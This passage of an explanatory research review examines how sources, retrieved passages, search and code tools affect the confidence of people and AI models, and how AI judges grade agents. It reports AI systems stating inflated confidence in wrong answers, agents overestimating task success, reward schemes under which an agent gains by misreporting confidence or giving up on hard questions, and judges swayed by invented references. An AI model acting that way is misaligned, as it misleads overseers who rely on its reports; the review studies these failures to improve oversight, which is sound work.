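Whether sources made people more overconfident overall is unclear, because the answer depends on how the confidence scale is converted to percentages. Sources raised accuracy from 44.5% to 52.6% and confidence from 4.74 to 5.47 on a 7-point scale. If 1 means 0% and 7 means 100%, confidence rose by 12 percentage points, more than the 8-point gain in accuracy. But a person guessing between two options should be 50% confident, and if 1 means 50%, confidence rose by only 6 points, less than accuracy did. With explanations alone, accuracy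 rose by 3 points, and confidence rose by more than that on either reading. This experiment is therefore stronger evidence that explanations cause overconfidence than that sources do.

Much of the benefit seems to have come from people who read the sources. When the AI was wrong, people who opened at least one link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links but opened none and 20% when there were no links. Forty-five participants wrote that they had overruled the AI when it conflicted with its sources. But people chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

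People opened a source for about a quarter of the answers that had any, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. In an earlier study, in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT in front of the researchers, the rate was 64%. People may check more when they know someone is watching, so supervised tests can make citations look more useful than they are in practice.

When the AI was wrong, people who had opened a source still got 63% of the questions wrong, even though the sources were real, relevant and generally accurate. They may not have found the relevant passage, or may have read it and still believed the AI.

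Adding an explanation removed most of the protection that sources gave against wrong answers. When the AI was wrong, participants' accuracy was 31.8% with sources alone, 23.1% with both sources and an explanation, and 21.8% with neither. Participants also opened links slightly less often when there was an explanation, but that difference could be due to chance. An explanation may satisfy readers enough that they give the sources less weight. When the AI was right, participants did best with both. For an AI that is right nearly all the time, showing both could therefore produce the highest overall accuracy, even though people would miss more of its errors than with sources alone.

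Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. For example, one of Theta's explanations put the share of South Americans living in Brazil at more than two-thirds, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People answered 30% of such questions correctly and agreed with the AI on the other 70%. When a wrong explanation was consistent, they answered 17% correctly. As with the planted errors in the study by Friedman and colleagues, most people accepted a conclusion that the text in front of them refuted.

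The experiment may also have made links seem more important than usual, because each participant saw some answers with sources and some without. Twenty-nine people said they had rejected answers because the sources were missing, and one called the lack of links "a red flag". Readers don't get that warning when every answer has links, as in many AI search products.

The way the researchers found the sources is another reason for caution. For a wrong answer, they asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, why that answer was correct. The pages it returned often contained the correct answer anyway, probably because few web pages support a wrong answer to a trivia question. On a disputed question, the same search would find plenty of supporting pages, and a reader could open every link and find only agreement, like the reader in the earlier example who sees three favourable sources out of ten.

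### Citations that don't support the claim

How much readers can learn from checking also depends on how often citations are faulty. Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 audit of AI search engines by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, which found that inaccurate sources and unsupported statements were frequent. Of the nine answers that Li and Aral collected from Google in January 2024, two had errors involving their citations. But all the sources that Kim and colleagues obtained from Perplexity in the summer of 2024 were real and relevant to the question. These findings come from small samples or old systems, so they are a poor guide to current error rates.

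Google's two errors show that some checks take more work than others. The title of the article linked to the inflation answer was enough to show that it was about deflation. The other answer said that adults aged 19 to 26 should have a tetanus booster every ten years, while the page it linked to recommended boosters for a much wider age range. To catch that error, a reader had to open the page and compare the ages. Ding and colleagues' experiment counted hovering over a citation to see the web address as a check, but that would not have revealed the error.

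Occasional checks also miss most faulty citations. Suppose 10 of 100 citations don't support their claims, and a reader thoroughly checks 10 at random. The reader will find one faulty citation on average, and has about a one-in-three chance of finding none. A reader who finds none may wrongly conclude that the citations are sound.

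## Retrieved passages given to a language model

A language model that uses retrieval receives the text of its sources as part of its input, whereas a reader can leave a citation unopened. In almost all the experiments below, the model does not choose what to look up and has to answer with the passages it is given.

### From question to answer

The developer first splits a collection of texts, such as Wikipedia, into short passages. When a question comes in, a search program scores how well each passage matches it. BM25, an older method, looks for shared words. Contriever, a newer one, converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The top few passages, often three to ten, go to the model with the question and an instruction.

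The search program returns a set number of passages even if the collection doesn't contain the answer. The model can also draw on what it learned in training, and how it combines the two depends partly on the instruction. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model instructed to answer only from the passages declined to answer in all 147 runs in which it received three irrelevant ones. The model was about six points more accurate with no passages and a different instruction than with ordinary retrieval. It could name the American football player Colin Kaepernick's team from memory, but replied "Not enough information" when the search had missed the relevant passage.

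### Too little to answer with

Most systems give the model more freedom than that, so it may answer when it should abstain. To study this, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) first defines a question as having sufficient context if and only if the passages support a plausible answer to it. If the question is which country Ali lives in, a passage placing him in Paris is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a passage about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

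The definition of sufficient passages does not require the answer they support to be correct, so a system can apply it without knowing the right answer. The drawback is that passages clearly supporting a false answer also count as sufficient.

The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the definition, with one worked example in its instructions. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. They then used it to classify questions from three datasets. FreshQA has 452 questions about facts that change over time, with hand-picked web pages, and 77% of its questions had sufficient context. Musique and HotpotQA questions often require combining several facts. The researchers drew 500 questions from each, and about 45% had sufficient context.

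The models tested all date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. When the passages contained enough information to answer the question, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered between 67% and 89% of questions correctly, depending on the dataset. When the passages didn't, the models got between 41% and 61% right. Some of these correct answers were to yes-or-no questions, and for others the passages supplied one missing fact and the model knew the rest.

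The 115 hand-labelled cases show the failures more clearly, because they include fewer questions that a model can answer without good passages. The context was insufficient in 52 of these cases.

| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23% | 62% | 15% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8% | 73% | 19% | 71% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 10% | 56% | 35% | 78% |
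| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 54% | 37% | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10% | 50% | 40% | 81% |

In these cases, every model abstained at least half the time, which does not fit the claim in the paper's introduction that models without sufficient context tend to give wrong answers more often than they abstain. But four of the five models were wrong at least seven times in ten when they did answer.

Joren and colleagues also compared how often models abstained with and without retrieval.

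| Model | Abstained without retrieval | Abstained with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

They suggest that having any passages makes a model more confident. This comparison doesn't test that, since it doesn't measure confidence, and useful passages should make a model abstain less anyway.

It is also unclear which questions the table covers. Gemini's 100% matches its result on FreshQA, but Claude's 52% can't be its rate for all of FreshQA, because the paper's other figures imply that it answered about 64% of those questions correctly with retrieval. The rates with retrieval for these two models may cover only the questions with insufficient context. If so, Gemini went from never answering to answering four-fifths of those questions, about half of them wrongly. That would be good evidence for the researchers'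 suggestion.

The paper reports all the outcomes for Mistral 7B, a small model. With retrieval, it gave fewer wrong answers, even on Musique, where it also abstained less. Its wrong answers on Musique fell slightly, from 64% to 59%, while abstentions fell from 30% to 12% and correct answers rose from 7% to 29%. On HotpotQA, wrong answers fell from 60% to 44%.

A system that refused to answer whenever the context was insufficient would lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the model's own estimate that its answer is correct with a smaller model's classification of whether the context is sufficient. A simple statistical formula uses both to predict which answers are wrong, and the system withholds those most likely to be wrong. For a given share of questions answered, this raised the proportion of correct answers by 2–10% compared with using the model's confidence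 alone. The gain varied, and there was none for Gemma on Musique. Where the method did help, the model's confidence must not have fully reflected whether the context was sufficient.

### When none of the passages help

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, controlled the passages directly. They gave small open models short factual questions with no passages, with ten unhelpful ones, or with a mixture. The unhelpful passages resembled the question in wording and meaning but did not contain the answer. Confidence was the agreement among 16 sampled answers. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 7B:

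| Passages | Answers given that were correct | Questions refused | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 3% | 0.245 |
| Ten unhelpful | 17% | 36% | 0.325 |
| One helpful, nine unhelpful | 86% | 0% | 0.079 |

The Brier score got worse when the model received only unhelpful passages. Accuracy had moved further from 50%, which should by itself have improved the score, so the model's confidence had become a worse guide to which answers were right.

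The model ended up badly overconfident because its accuracy fell so far. Its confidence became more spread out rather than simply rising, and it refused more than a third of the questions that it could answer without any passages. In Oskamp's study, by contrast, accuracy barely changed and confidence climbed.

The result also depends on how the researchers measured confidence. When they measured it by agreement between samples, ten unhelpful passages worsened Llama's Brier score on English questions from 0.127 to 0.192. When the model stated its confidence along with a single answer, the same passages improved the score from 0.445 to 0.139. These scores leave out refusals, so part of the improvement may come from the model declining the questions on which it would have been most overconfident.

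Passages that support a false answer may do more harm than unhelpful ones. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) used only questions that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 could already answer, so the passages caused any new errors. As the share of misleading passages rose, both models became less accurate and gave their wrong answers more confidently.

The last row of the table is strong evidence for retrieval. One helpful passage among nine unhelpful ones doubled accuracy and cut the Brier score by two-thirds. With a helpful passage, the models tended to be slightly underconfident, except on questions they could not answer on their own.

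### Noise beside the right passage

Liu and colleagues tested how unhelpful passages affect a model that already has the correct one. They gave models the correct passage alone or with two others written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. These added passages contradicted the correct one, shared its topic or were irrelevant. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B and for a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, averaged over four datasets and every position of the correct passage.

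| Passages | ECE, Llama | AUC, Llama | ECE, DeepSeek version | AUC, DeepSeek version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct passage only | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| Plus two that contradict it | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Plus two on the same topic | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Plus two irrelevant | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.61 |

Contradictory passages hurt calibration by far the most. The models were often wrong when given them, yet stated about the same confidence as with the correct passage alone. In one example, three passages named three different home planets for an alien in *The Simpsons*. The model identified the conflict, chose one of the two false answers and gave it 80% confidence.

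Both same-topic and irrelevant passages raised the models' average confidence on the two datasets for which the researchers plotted it. The result for irrelevant passages is the most direct evidence here that simply adding text can make a model more confident. Irrelevant passages raised Llama's calibration error by 7 points but the DeepSeek version's by only about 1. Discrimination worsened more consistently, with the AUC falling in both models.

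These experiments compare noisy passages with a perfect one, which real search programs often fail to find. Liu and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated with real retrieval than with no retrieval. Across four small models and the same datasets, average calibration error was 0.59 without passages, 0.46 with passages from BM25 and 0.49 with those from Contriever. An error of 0.46 is still very large, but the drop doesn't support the idea that retrieval in general makes models more overconfident. The researchers note that earlier work by Heydar Soudani and colleagues found the opposite for most other measures of confidence, such as those based on token probabilities or repeated sampling.

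### Training against overconfidence

Training models to say "I don't know" can backfire. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral on examples in which a fifth of the answers were "I don't know", and its abstention rate on Musique questions fell from 12% to about 2%. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite problem after training Qwen to refuse questions it could not answer from memory. When given ten unhelpful passages, it refused 68% of the questions it could have answered, and its Brier score worsened from 0.325 to 0.408. Including unhelpful passages in the training reduced these mistaken refusals to 27% and the Brier score to 0.216.

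NOVA, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, also trains on noisy passages, but it targets stated confidence. It teaches a model three rules:

- If the passages contradict each other, answer from memory and give a confidence that fits.
- Ignore irrelevant passages.
- If no passage helps, answer from memory.

To produce training examples, each model answered each question many times. Each time, it sorted the passages by usefulness, then gave an answer and its confidence in that answer. The researchers kept only responses that sorted the passages correctly and applied the rules. For each question, they then chose the response whose confidence was closest to 100% if its answer was right, or to 0% if it was wrong. This left fewer than 2,000 examples per model.

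Average calibration error across the four models fell from 0.41 to 0.30, and average AUC rose from 0.66 to 0.73. Putting the rules in the prompt, without any training, reduced the error to 0.35, about half of the full improvement. Accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points for three models but fell by about 5% for Llama, which had the largest gain in calibration.

The trained model also got the *Simpsons* question wrong, but with 10% confidence instead of 80%. That helps an overseer who uses confidence to decide what to check. The drawback of the first rule is that one of the conflicting passages may be right and the model's memory may be out of date, a risk the researchers accept for the sake of caution. It would be better to weigh the passages by their reliability, but these models had no good way to estimate it.

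Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several responses to each question and learns to favour those that earn higher rewards. Each question came with the same five Wikipedia passages throughout. The reward for an answer was:

reward = (+1 if correct, −1 if wrong) − 0.5 × (confidence − outcome)²

The last term is the Brier score for a single answer. A wrong answer receives −1.41 at 90% confidence and −1.05 at 30%, so confident errors get a larger penalty. Confidence is the average probability of the tokens in the answer, not a number written in the model's response.

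The reward for abstaining depends on how well the model did when it answered the same question. Abstaining earns +0.44 if the model got one of its six answers right, and −0.44 if it got five right. This discourages the needless refusals that Zhou and colleagues found.

Across two small models and three datasets, average calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.24, a reduction of 31%. But this figure covers only the questions that the models chose to answer, and training changed which ones those were. On one dataset, Natural Questions, the paper's figures imply the following outcomes for Llama 3 8B:

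| | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27% | 36% | 37% |
| After training | 27% | 61% | 12% |

Training removed two-thirds of the wrong answers and almost none of the correct ones, which is an excellent result for an overseer. It is less clear whether the model became better at judging its confidence in any given answer, because it may simply have stopped answering the questions on which it was most overconfident. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version without the confidence penalty, which was only slightly less accurate on the questions it answered. They do not report its calibration error, so the penalty's own contribution is unknown.

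### When search raised accuracy to 89%

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) found the largest gain from added evidence. The researchers took 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors label many findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence. They removed the labels and asked models to guess them. Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed 48.7% correctly from memory and 89.3% when it could search the web. Unlike the other models in this section, it ran its own searches.

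Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than reasoning, but the searches may have returned the labels themselves. The IPCC reports are public and print the label in brackets at the end of each statement, so a model that finds the original statement also finds its label. The researchers' own dataset, which pairs every statement with its label, is public too. They acknowledge that models may have seen the reports in training, but they report no check on what the searches returned. A fairer test would block both sources or use statements from an unpublished report.

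Even without this problem, the experiment would reveal little about overconfidence as defined here, because the study did not ask the models how sure they were of their guesses. The IPCC label they had to guess describes how strongly experts believe a statement, and a model can be certain, and right, that the experts have low confidence in it. The study uses "overconfidence" to mean a tendency to guess labels that are too high.

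The results on longer reasoning do not depend on search. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, guessed 41.7% of the labels correctly with no reasoning and 45.0% with a little. Its accuracy fell to 35.7% when it could use up to 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. With 300 statements, each figure has a margin of error of more than 5 points, so exactly how accuracy changes with the amount of reasoning is uncertain.

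The bias towards high labels grew more clearly. The model's guesses averaged 6% higher than the experts' labels without reasoning and 21% higher with up to 384 tokens of reasoning. On a second task, judging how strongly experts believe that various substances and exposures cause cancer, the bias grew from 16% to 36%, and accuracy fell from 67% to 62% as soon as the model reasoned at all. Reasoning gives a model more text to work from, but no new evidence from outside the model.

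## AI agents that search compared with AI agents that run code

Unlike a model given fixed passages, an agent decides what to search for and when to stop. Some agents can also write a program, run it and read the output. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Confidence Dichotomy* that searching makes an agent overconfident, while running code reduces overconfidence.

### One small model in three set-ups

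The experiment used Qwen2.5-3B, an open model far weaker than current ones. In the first set-up, the model answered from memory. In the second, the researchers told it in its instructions that it could use a tool. In the third, they also trained it with reinforcement learning to use the tool.

For factual questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the tool was a program that searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia in the main experiments. For maths, the tool ran Python code. The maths problems came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American school competition, and from MATH-500, an easier set.

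The researchers compared the model's average stated confidence on questions that all three set-ups got wrong. Because the questions are the same for each set-up, a tool can't change the average merely by changing which questions the model gets wrong.

| Questions | Tool | Accuracy: no tool | Prompted | Trained | Confidence when wrong: no tool | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
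| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5% | 34.3% | 43.1% | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7% | 22.4% | 27.4% | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2% | 4.4% | 18.2% | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7% | 5.8% | 19.8% | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Search raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers, and code lowered it. The differences between the first and third set-ups were statistically significant.

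### The gap over all questions

Overconfidence can mean confidence in wrong answers, or confidence that exceeds accuracy overall. On Natural Questions, trained search raised confidence in wrong answers by 7 points, but accuracy rose by 28 points, so the overall gap between confidence and accuracy probably narrowed.

The paper doesn't give average confidence for all answers, but a rough estimate is possible if we assume that the model was as confident in its other answers as in the shared wrong ones. Without tools, the gap on Natural Questions is then 87.9 − 15.5, or about 72 points. With trained search, it is 94.8 − 43.1, or about 52. The same calculation for every set-up gives:

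| Questions | Estimated gap: no tool | Prompted | Trained | Measured calibration error (ECE), trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 72 points | 56 | 52 | 53 |
| HotpotQA | 67 points | 69 | 69 | 70 |
| AIME 2024 | 85 points | 87 | 69 | 69 |
| AIME 2025 | 81 points | 85 | 68 | 69 |
| MATH-500 | 34 points | 43 | 12 | 15 |

For the trained agents, the estimates are close to the measured calibration errors, but the estimates for the other two set-ups can't be checked this way. Without tools, the model may have been less confident on the questions that it later got right with search, but only a much lower confidence would overturn the result for Natural Questions. If all three set-ups failed on the same half of the questions, the model's confidence without tools on the other half would have to average below 49%, compared with 88% on the shared errors.

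By this estimate, trained search narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy on Natural Questions by about as much as trained code did on the maths problems. On HotpotQA, where accuracy rose by only 9 points, the gap hardly changed and may have widened slightly. Prompted code lowered confidence in wrong answers but lowered accuracy by more, so the gap probably grew on all three sets of maths problems.

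To settle the matter, the paper would have to report average confidence over all questions in each set-up, and calibration error for the two untrained set-ups. Reporting average confidence separately for right and wrong answers would also show whether search made confidence a better or worse guide to which answers to trust.

Because confidence in wrong answers rises, an overseer who accepts every answer above 90% confidence would probably accept a larger share of the search agent's errors. But there would also be fewer errors, about 57 per hundred questions instead of 85.

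### Searches that always return something

Xuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often crashes or prints an error message, which signals that something is wrong. A search nearly always returns passages, even when they don't answer the question, and these often look like support because they share words with the question. The researchers also suggest that the model treats the search itself as due diligence.

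This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. If it is right, confidence should fall after a program crashes, but not after one runs smoothly and prints a wrong answer. The researchers could check this by comparing confidence in the wrong maths answers where the code crashed with confidence in those where it ran.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) gives the account some indirect support. On AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated apps and can fail without seeing an error, the agents' stated confidence had an average AUC of 0.72. A method that drew on the agents' past experience reached 0.86. Its advantage was largest where failures produced no error, which suggests that agents have trouble noticing such failures.

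The two halves of the experiment by Xuan and colleagues differ in their questions and starting confidence as well as their tools. A maths problem contains everything needed to solve it, while a factual question may depend on a passage that the search misses. Confidence in wrong maths answers was already about 97% without tools, so it could fall a long way but hardly rise. A fairer comparison would test both tools on the same questions, such as ones about dates or quantities that an agent could either look up or calculate.

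The effects of training are also hard to separate from those of the tools, because no group was trained without a tool. Rewarding a model only for correct answers can encourage confident guessing, as the researchers note. On Natural Questions, about two-thirds of the rise in confidence came with training and a third with access to search. But training can't be the whole explanation, because confidence in wrong maths answers fell further after training.

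One of the paper's later results is evidence against the idea that noisy search results necessarily cause severe overconfidence. On SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions, the trained search agent was right 34.8% of the time with the 2018 Wikipedia and had a calibration error of 0.61. With live web search, which the researchers consider noisier, it was right 76.2% of the time, so it could have been overconfident by at most 24 points on average.

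Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested the quality of search more directly in *BrowseComp-Plus* by giving the same agents either a weak or a strong search program for the same 100,000 documents. The 830 questions came from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find but easy to check.

| Agent | Accuracy: weak search | Strong search | Calibration error: weak search | Strong search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
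| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 13.5% | 9.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 12.6% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 22.0% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 69.0% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 57.4% | 59.8% |

In the main comparison, better search raised accuracy for all nine agents that reported their confidence, and it lowered calibration error for all but o3 and Qwen3-32B. Some of the improvement in calibration may come from the hard–easy effect, since better search makes the questions easier.

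### A reward for honest confidence

To reduce overconfidence, Xuan and colleagues trained search agents with a reward that depends on the agent's stated confidence, q, on a scale from 0 to 1:

reward for a correct answer = 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²)

reward for a wrong answer = −β₂ × q²

The two β values set the weight given to confidence. If both are 1, a wrong answer with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and a correct answer with 30% confidence earns 1 + (1 − 0.49), or 1.51. A correct answer always earns at least 1, and a wrong one never earns more than 0.

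An earlier method, RLCR, gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the Brier score. It would give the same two answers −0.81 and 0.51. Under RLCR, a correct answer with 0% confidence gets 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer with 0% confidence. An agent that honestly reports its chance p of being right has an expected reward of p² under RLCR and p + p² under the new reward. Raising that chance from 0 to 10% on a hard question therefore adds only 0.01 to the expected reward under RLCR, but 0.11 under the new reward. An agent trained with RLCR loses little by giving up on hard questions and reporting 0% confidence in its answers.

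Something like this seems to have happened. RLCR reduced the small model's calibration error on Natural Questions to 0.09, but its accuracy was only 22.3%, about half that of the ordinary search agent. The new reward improved calibration less but preserved accuracy:

| Questions | Accuracy: ordinary training | New reward | ECE: ordinary training | New reward | AUC: ordinary training | New reward |
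|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 43.1% | 45.5% | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| HotpotQA | 27.4% | 29.2% | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| SimpleQA-verified | 34.8% | 36.6% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The rise in AUC matters most to an overseer, because subtracting the same amount from every confidence score would have improved calibration without raising AUC. Two slightly larger models also became better calibrated. The reward helped the code agent too, but its calibration error on AIME 2024 fell only from 0.69 to 0.57, so running code had evidently not made that agent well calibrated.

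The new reward is less different from RLCR than it looks. If β₁ and β₂ have the same value β, it can be rewritten, with "correct" equal to 1 or 0, as:

reward = (1 + β) × [correct − (β / (1 + β)) × (q − correct)²]

This is RLCR with less weight on the Brier score, multiplied by a constant. With β = 0.5, the weight is one-third, which the researchers also tested. If the two β values differ, the agent no longer gets the highest average reward by reporting its true confidence. For example, when β₂ is twice β₁, an agent that is 70% sure does best by reporting 54%.

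An independent test by Xu, Liang and colleagues (*DualStake*, 2026) was less favourable. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model in several ways and averaged the results over eight sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.0% | 0.52 |
| Reward from Xuan and colleagues | 33.5% | 0.30 |
| RLCR | 36.7% | 0.19 |
| DualStake | 37.5% | 0.18 |

Here RLCR gave better calibration than the newer reward, with almost no loss of accuracy. On TriviaQA, a fairly easy set, the newer reward raised calibration error from 0.27 to 0.42. Some of that error must be underconfidence, because the agent was right 63.5% of the time, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.365. These results leave it unclear which reward is better, though both reduced average calibration error in both studies.

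Xu and colleagues also rescaled the ordinary agent's confidence after training, which gave the lowest calibration error of all, 0.15. But the rescaled agent's AUC was only 0.54, and its Brier score was 0.249, almost the same as the 0.25 an agent would get by saying 50% every time. An overseer would learn very little from the agent's confidence.

In their own method, the agent reports its confidence twice, once after the last search and again after the answer. In four models without calibration training, the first report was better calibrated, even though the agent had seen the same evidence both times. Committing to an answer may itself add confidence. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly proposes that agents are overconfident because they tend to justify an action they have committed to instead of criticising it.

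### Confidence as a reason to try again

An overconfident agent can still be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested two much larger open models, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1, on BrowseComp. Both were badly overconfident, and neither was right more than 53% of the time when it stated 90–94% confidence. But each model's accuracy was close to zero when it stated less than 70% confidence, and more than double its overall average when it stated over 95%.

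The researchers used this pattern to decide when an agent should start again. If its confidence was below a threshold set on other questions, it made another attempt, with a maximum of ten attempts. In the most successful version, the agent also saw the answers it had already rejected and had to give a different one.

| Method | gpt-oss-120b: accuracy | Attempts | DeepSeek-V3.1: accuracy | Attempts |
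|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8% | 1 | 29.5% | 1 |
| Most common of ten answers | 47.5% | 10 | 36.7% | 10 |
| Retry when confidence is low | 54.5% | 3.9 | 41.8% | 5.7 |

Retrying beat a majority vote on these questions with about half as many attempts or fewer. On a Chinese version of the benchmark, gpt-oss-120b did better with retrying than with voting, but DeepSeek did slightly worse with retrying.

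The instructions may have made low confidence unusually informative. Agents had to assume that every question had an answer, and they were never allowed to say that they couldn't find it. An agent that had found nothing still had to name an answer, and could signal that it was guessing only by giving a low confidence score. That would help explain why accuracy was so poor when confidence was below 70%.

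### Tests of larger agents in 2026

In *LoHoSearch*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that newer agents were overconfident, but that their confidence still helped identify correct answers. They built 544 very hard questions from links between obscure Wikipedia pages and removed those that an older agent could answer repeatedly. GPT-5.5, the most accurate model, got 34.7% right and had a calibration error of 48%. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 13.3% right, with a calibration error of 72%. Some models left out their confidence, which makes the calibration errors less reliable, and the hard–easy effect may explain part of the overconfidence. Yet when DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered each question 16 times, choosing its most confident answer raised accuracy from 9.3% to 24.6%, a larger gain than voting produced.

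Poor evidence seems to hurt even strong agents. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, translated the documents that agents needed for the BrowseComp-Plus questions, mostly into languages other than English, but left the questions in English. DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched more often, 35 times per question instead of 29, but its accuracy fell from 64.7% to 42.3% and its calibration error rose from 11.9% to 19.4%. If the calibration error is mostly overconfidence, the agent's average confidence fell by roughly 15 percentage points while its accuracy fell by 22.

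*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) kept the useful documents the same and added irrelevant ones. Six agents answered 41 questions about invented financial records, three times each, using tools that could search files and run code. Accuracy fell by 4 to 18 points when the agents had to find the useful documents among the irrelevant ones. The published figures for two of the agents imply that overconfidence rose from about 16 points to about 19 for GPT-5.6-sol and from about 2 points to about 8 for Claude Fable 5.

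The exact gaps are uncertain because the automatic grader marked some correct answers as wrong. GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in nearly every answer, so its confidence was little help in finding the wrong ones. Being able to run code did not prevent this, though the questions mainly required finding and combining facts.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate whether another run of the same model would complete, or had completed, a difficult programming task. The estimating agents could read the code but not run it.

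| Model | Actual success | Estimate after seeing the finished work | AUC before any work | AUC after seeing the finished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished work did not help the agents tell successes from failures, and may have made them slightly worse at it, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. This fits the idea that agents become less confident when they see code fail, since an agent that only reads a program never sees that happen. But no group could run the code, so the study can't show that running it would have helped.

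More information sometimes made these agents less confident. When they watched a task in progress, their average estimate of its chance of success fell between the first quarter and the third, from 58% to 17% for Claude and from 67% to 47% for GPT. The estimates fell by similar amounts whether the task was going to succeed or fail, so the added doubt was almost as poor a guide to the outcome as the earlier confidence.

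Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, also tracked the confidence of four models during tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number. Averaging over whole tasks hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later stages.

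## AI judges that gather their own evidence

The records of what agents do are too long and too numerous for people to grade, so developers increasingly leave the grading to AI judges. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that human graders are slow, expensive and often disagree, while older automatic measures work only on tasks with a definite right answer. Developers use AI judges' verdicts to compare models, select training data and set rewards in reinforcement learning, so a judge's mistakes can also affect the next model.

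### Reading and checking

Many AI judges can only read the text they are given, so if an agent reports that it has copied 200 customer records into a database, they can't check. A judge with tools can open the database and count the records, run the agent's code or look up a disputed fact.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, tested the same models as judges with and without tools, on 516 records of agents' work. They scored the judges by F1, which combines precision (the share of approved work that was really successful) with recall (the share of successful work that the judge approved):

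F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Tools raised GPT-5-mini's score from 59 to 72 out of 100 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64 to 77. These are large gains, but the scores are less impressive than they look, because a judge that approves everything would score 67 if half the work is successful.

Tools do not always help this much. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, asked judges to choose between two long factual answers, one of which contained planted errors. With simple instructions, GPT-4o chose correctly 63% of the time, and adding web search raised this to 81%. More detailed instructions, which told it to write its own answer first, helped nearly as much as search. With them, it chose correctly 78% of the time without search and 80% with it.

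### Fake references and author labels

Researchers had already found that AI judges that only read the answers respond to signs of authority. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent a plausible reference and add it to one of two answers. ChatGPT kept its original choice in 66% of cases, compared with 91% when it judged the unaltered answers twice. For GPT-4-Turbo the figures were 85% and 86%, so the fake references had almost no measurable effect. The other four judges were 5 to 14 percentage points less consistent with the fake reference than without it. These figures count every change of choice, including any changes away from the answer with the reference, so they don't show on their own that the judges favored that answer. However, the judges also gave references as a reason for preferring an answer.

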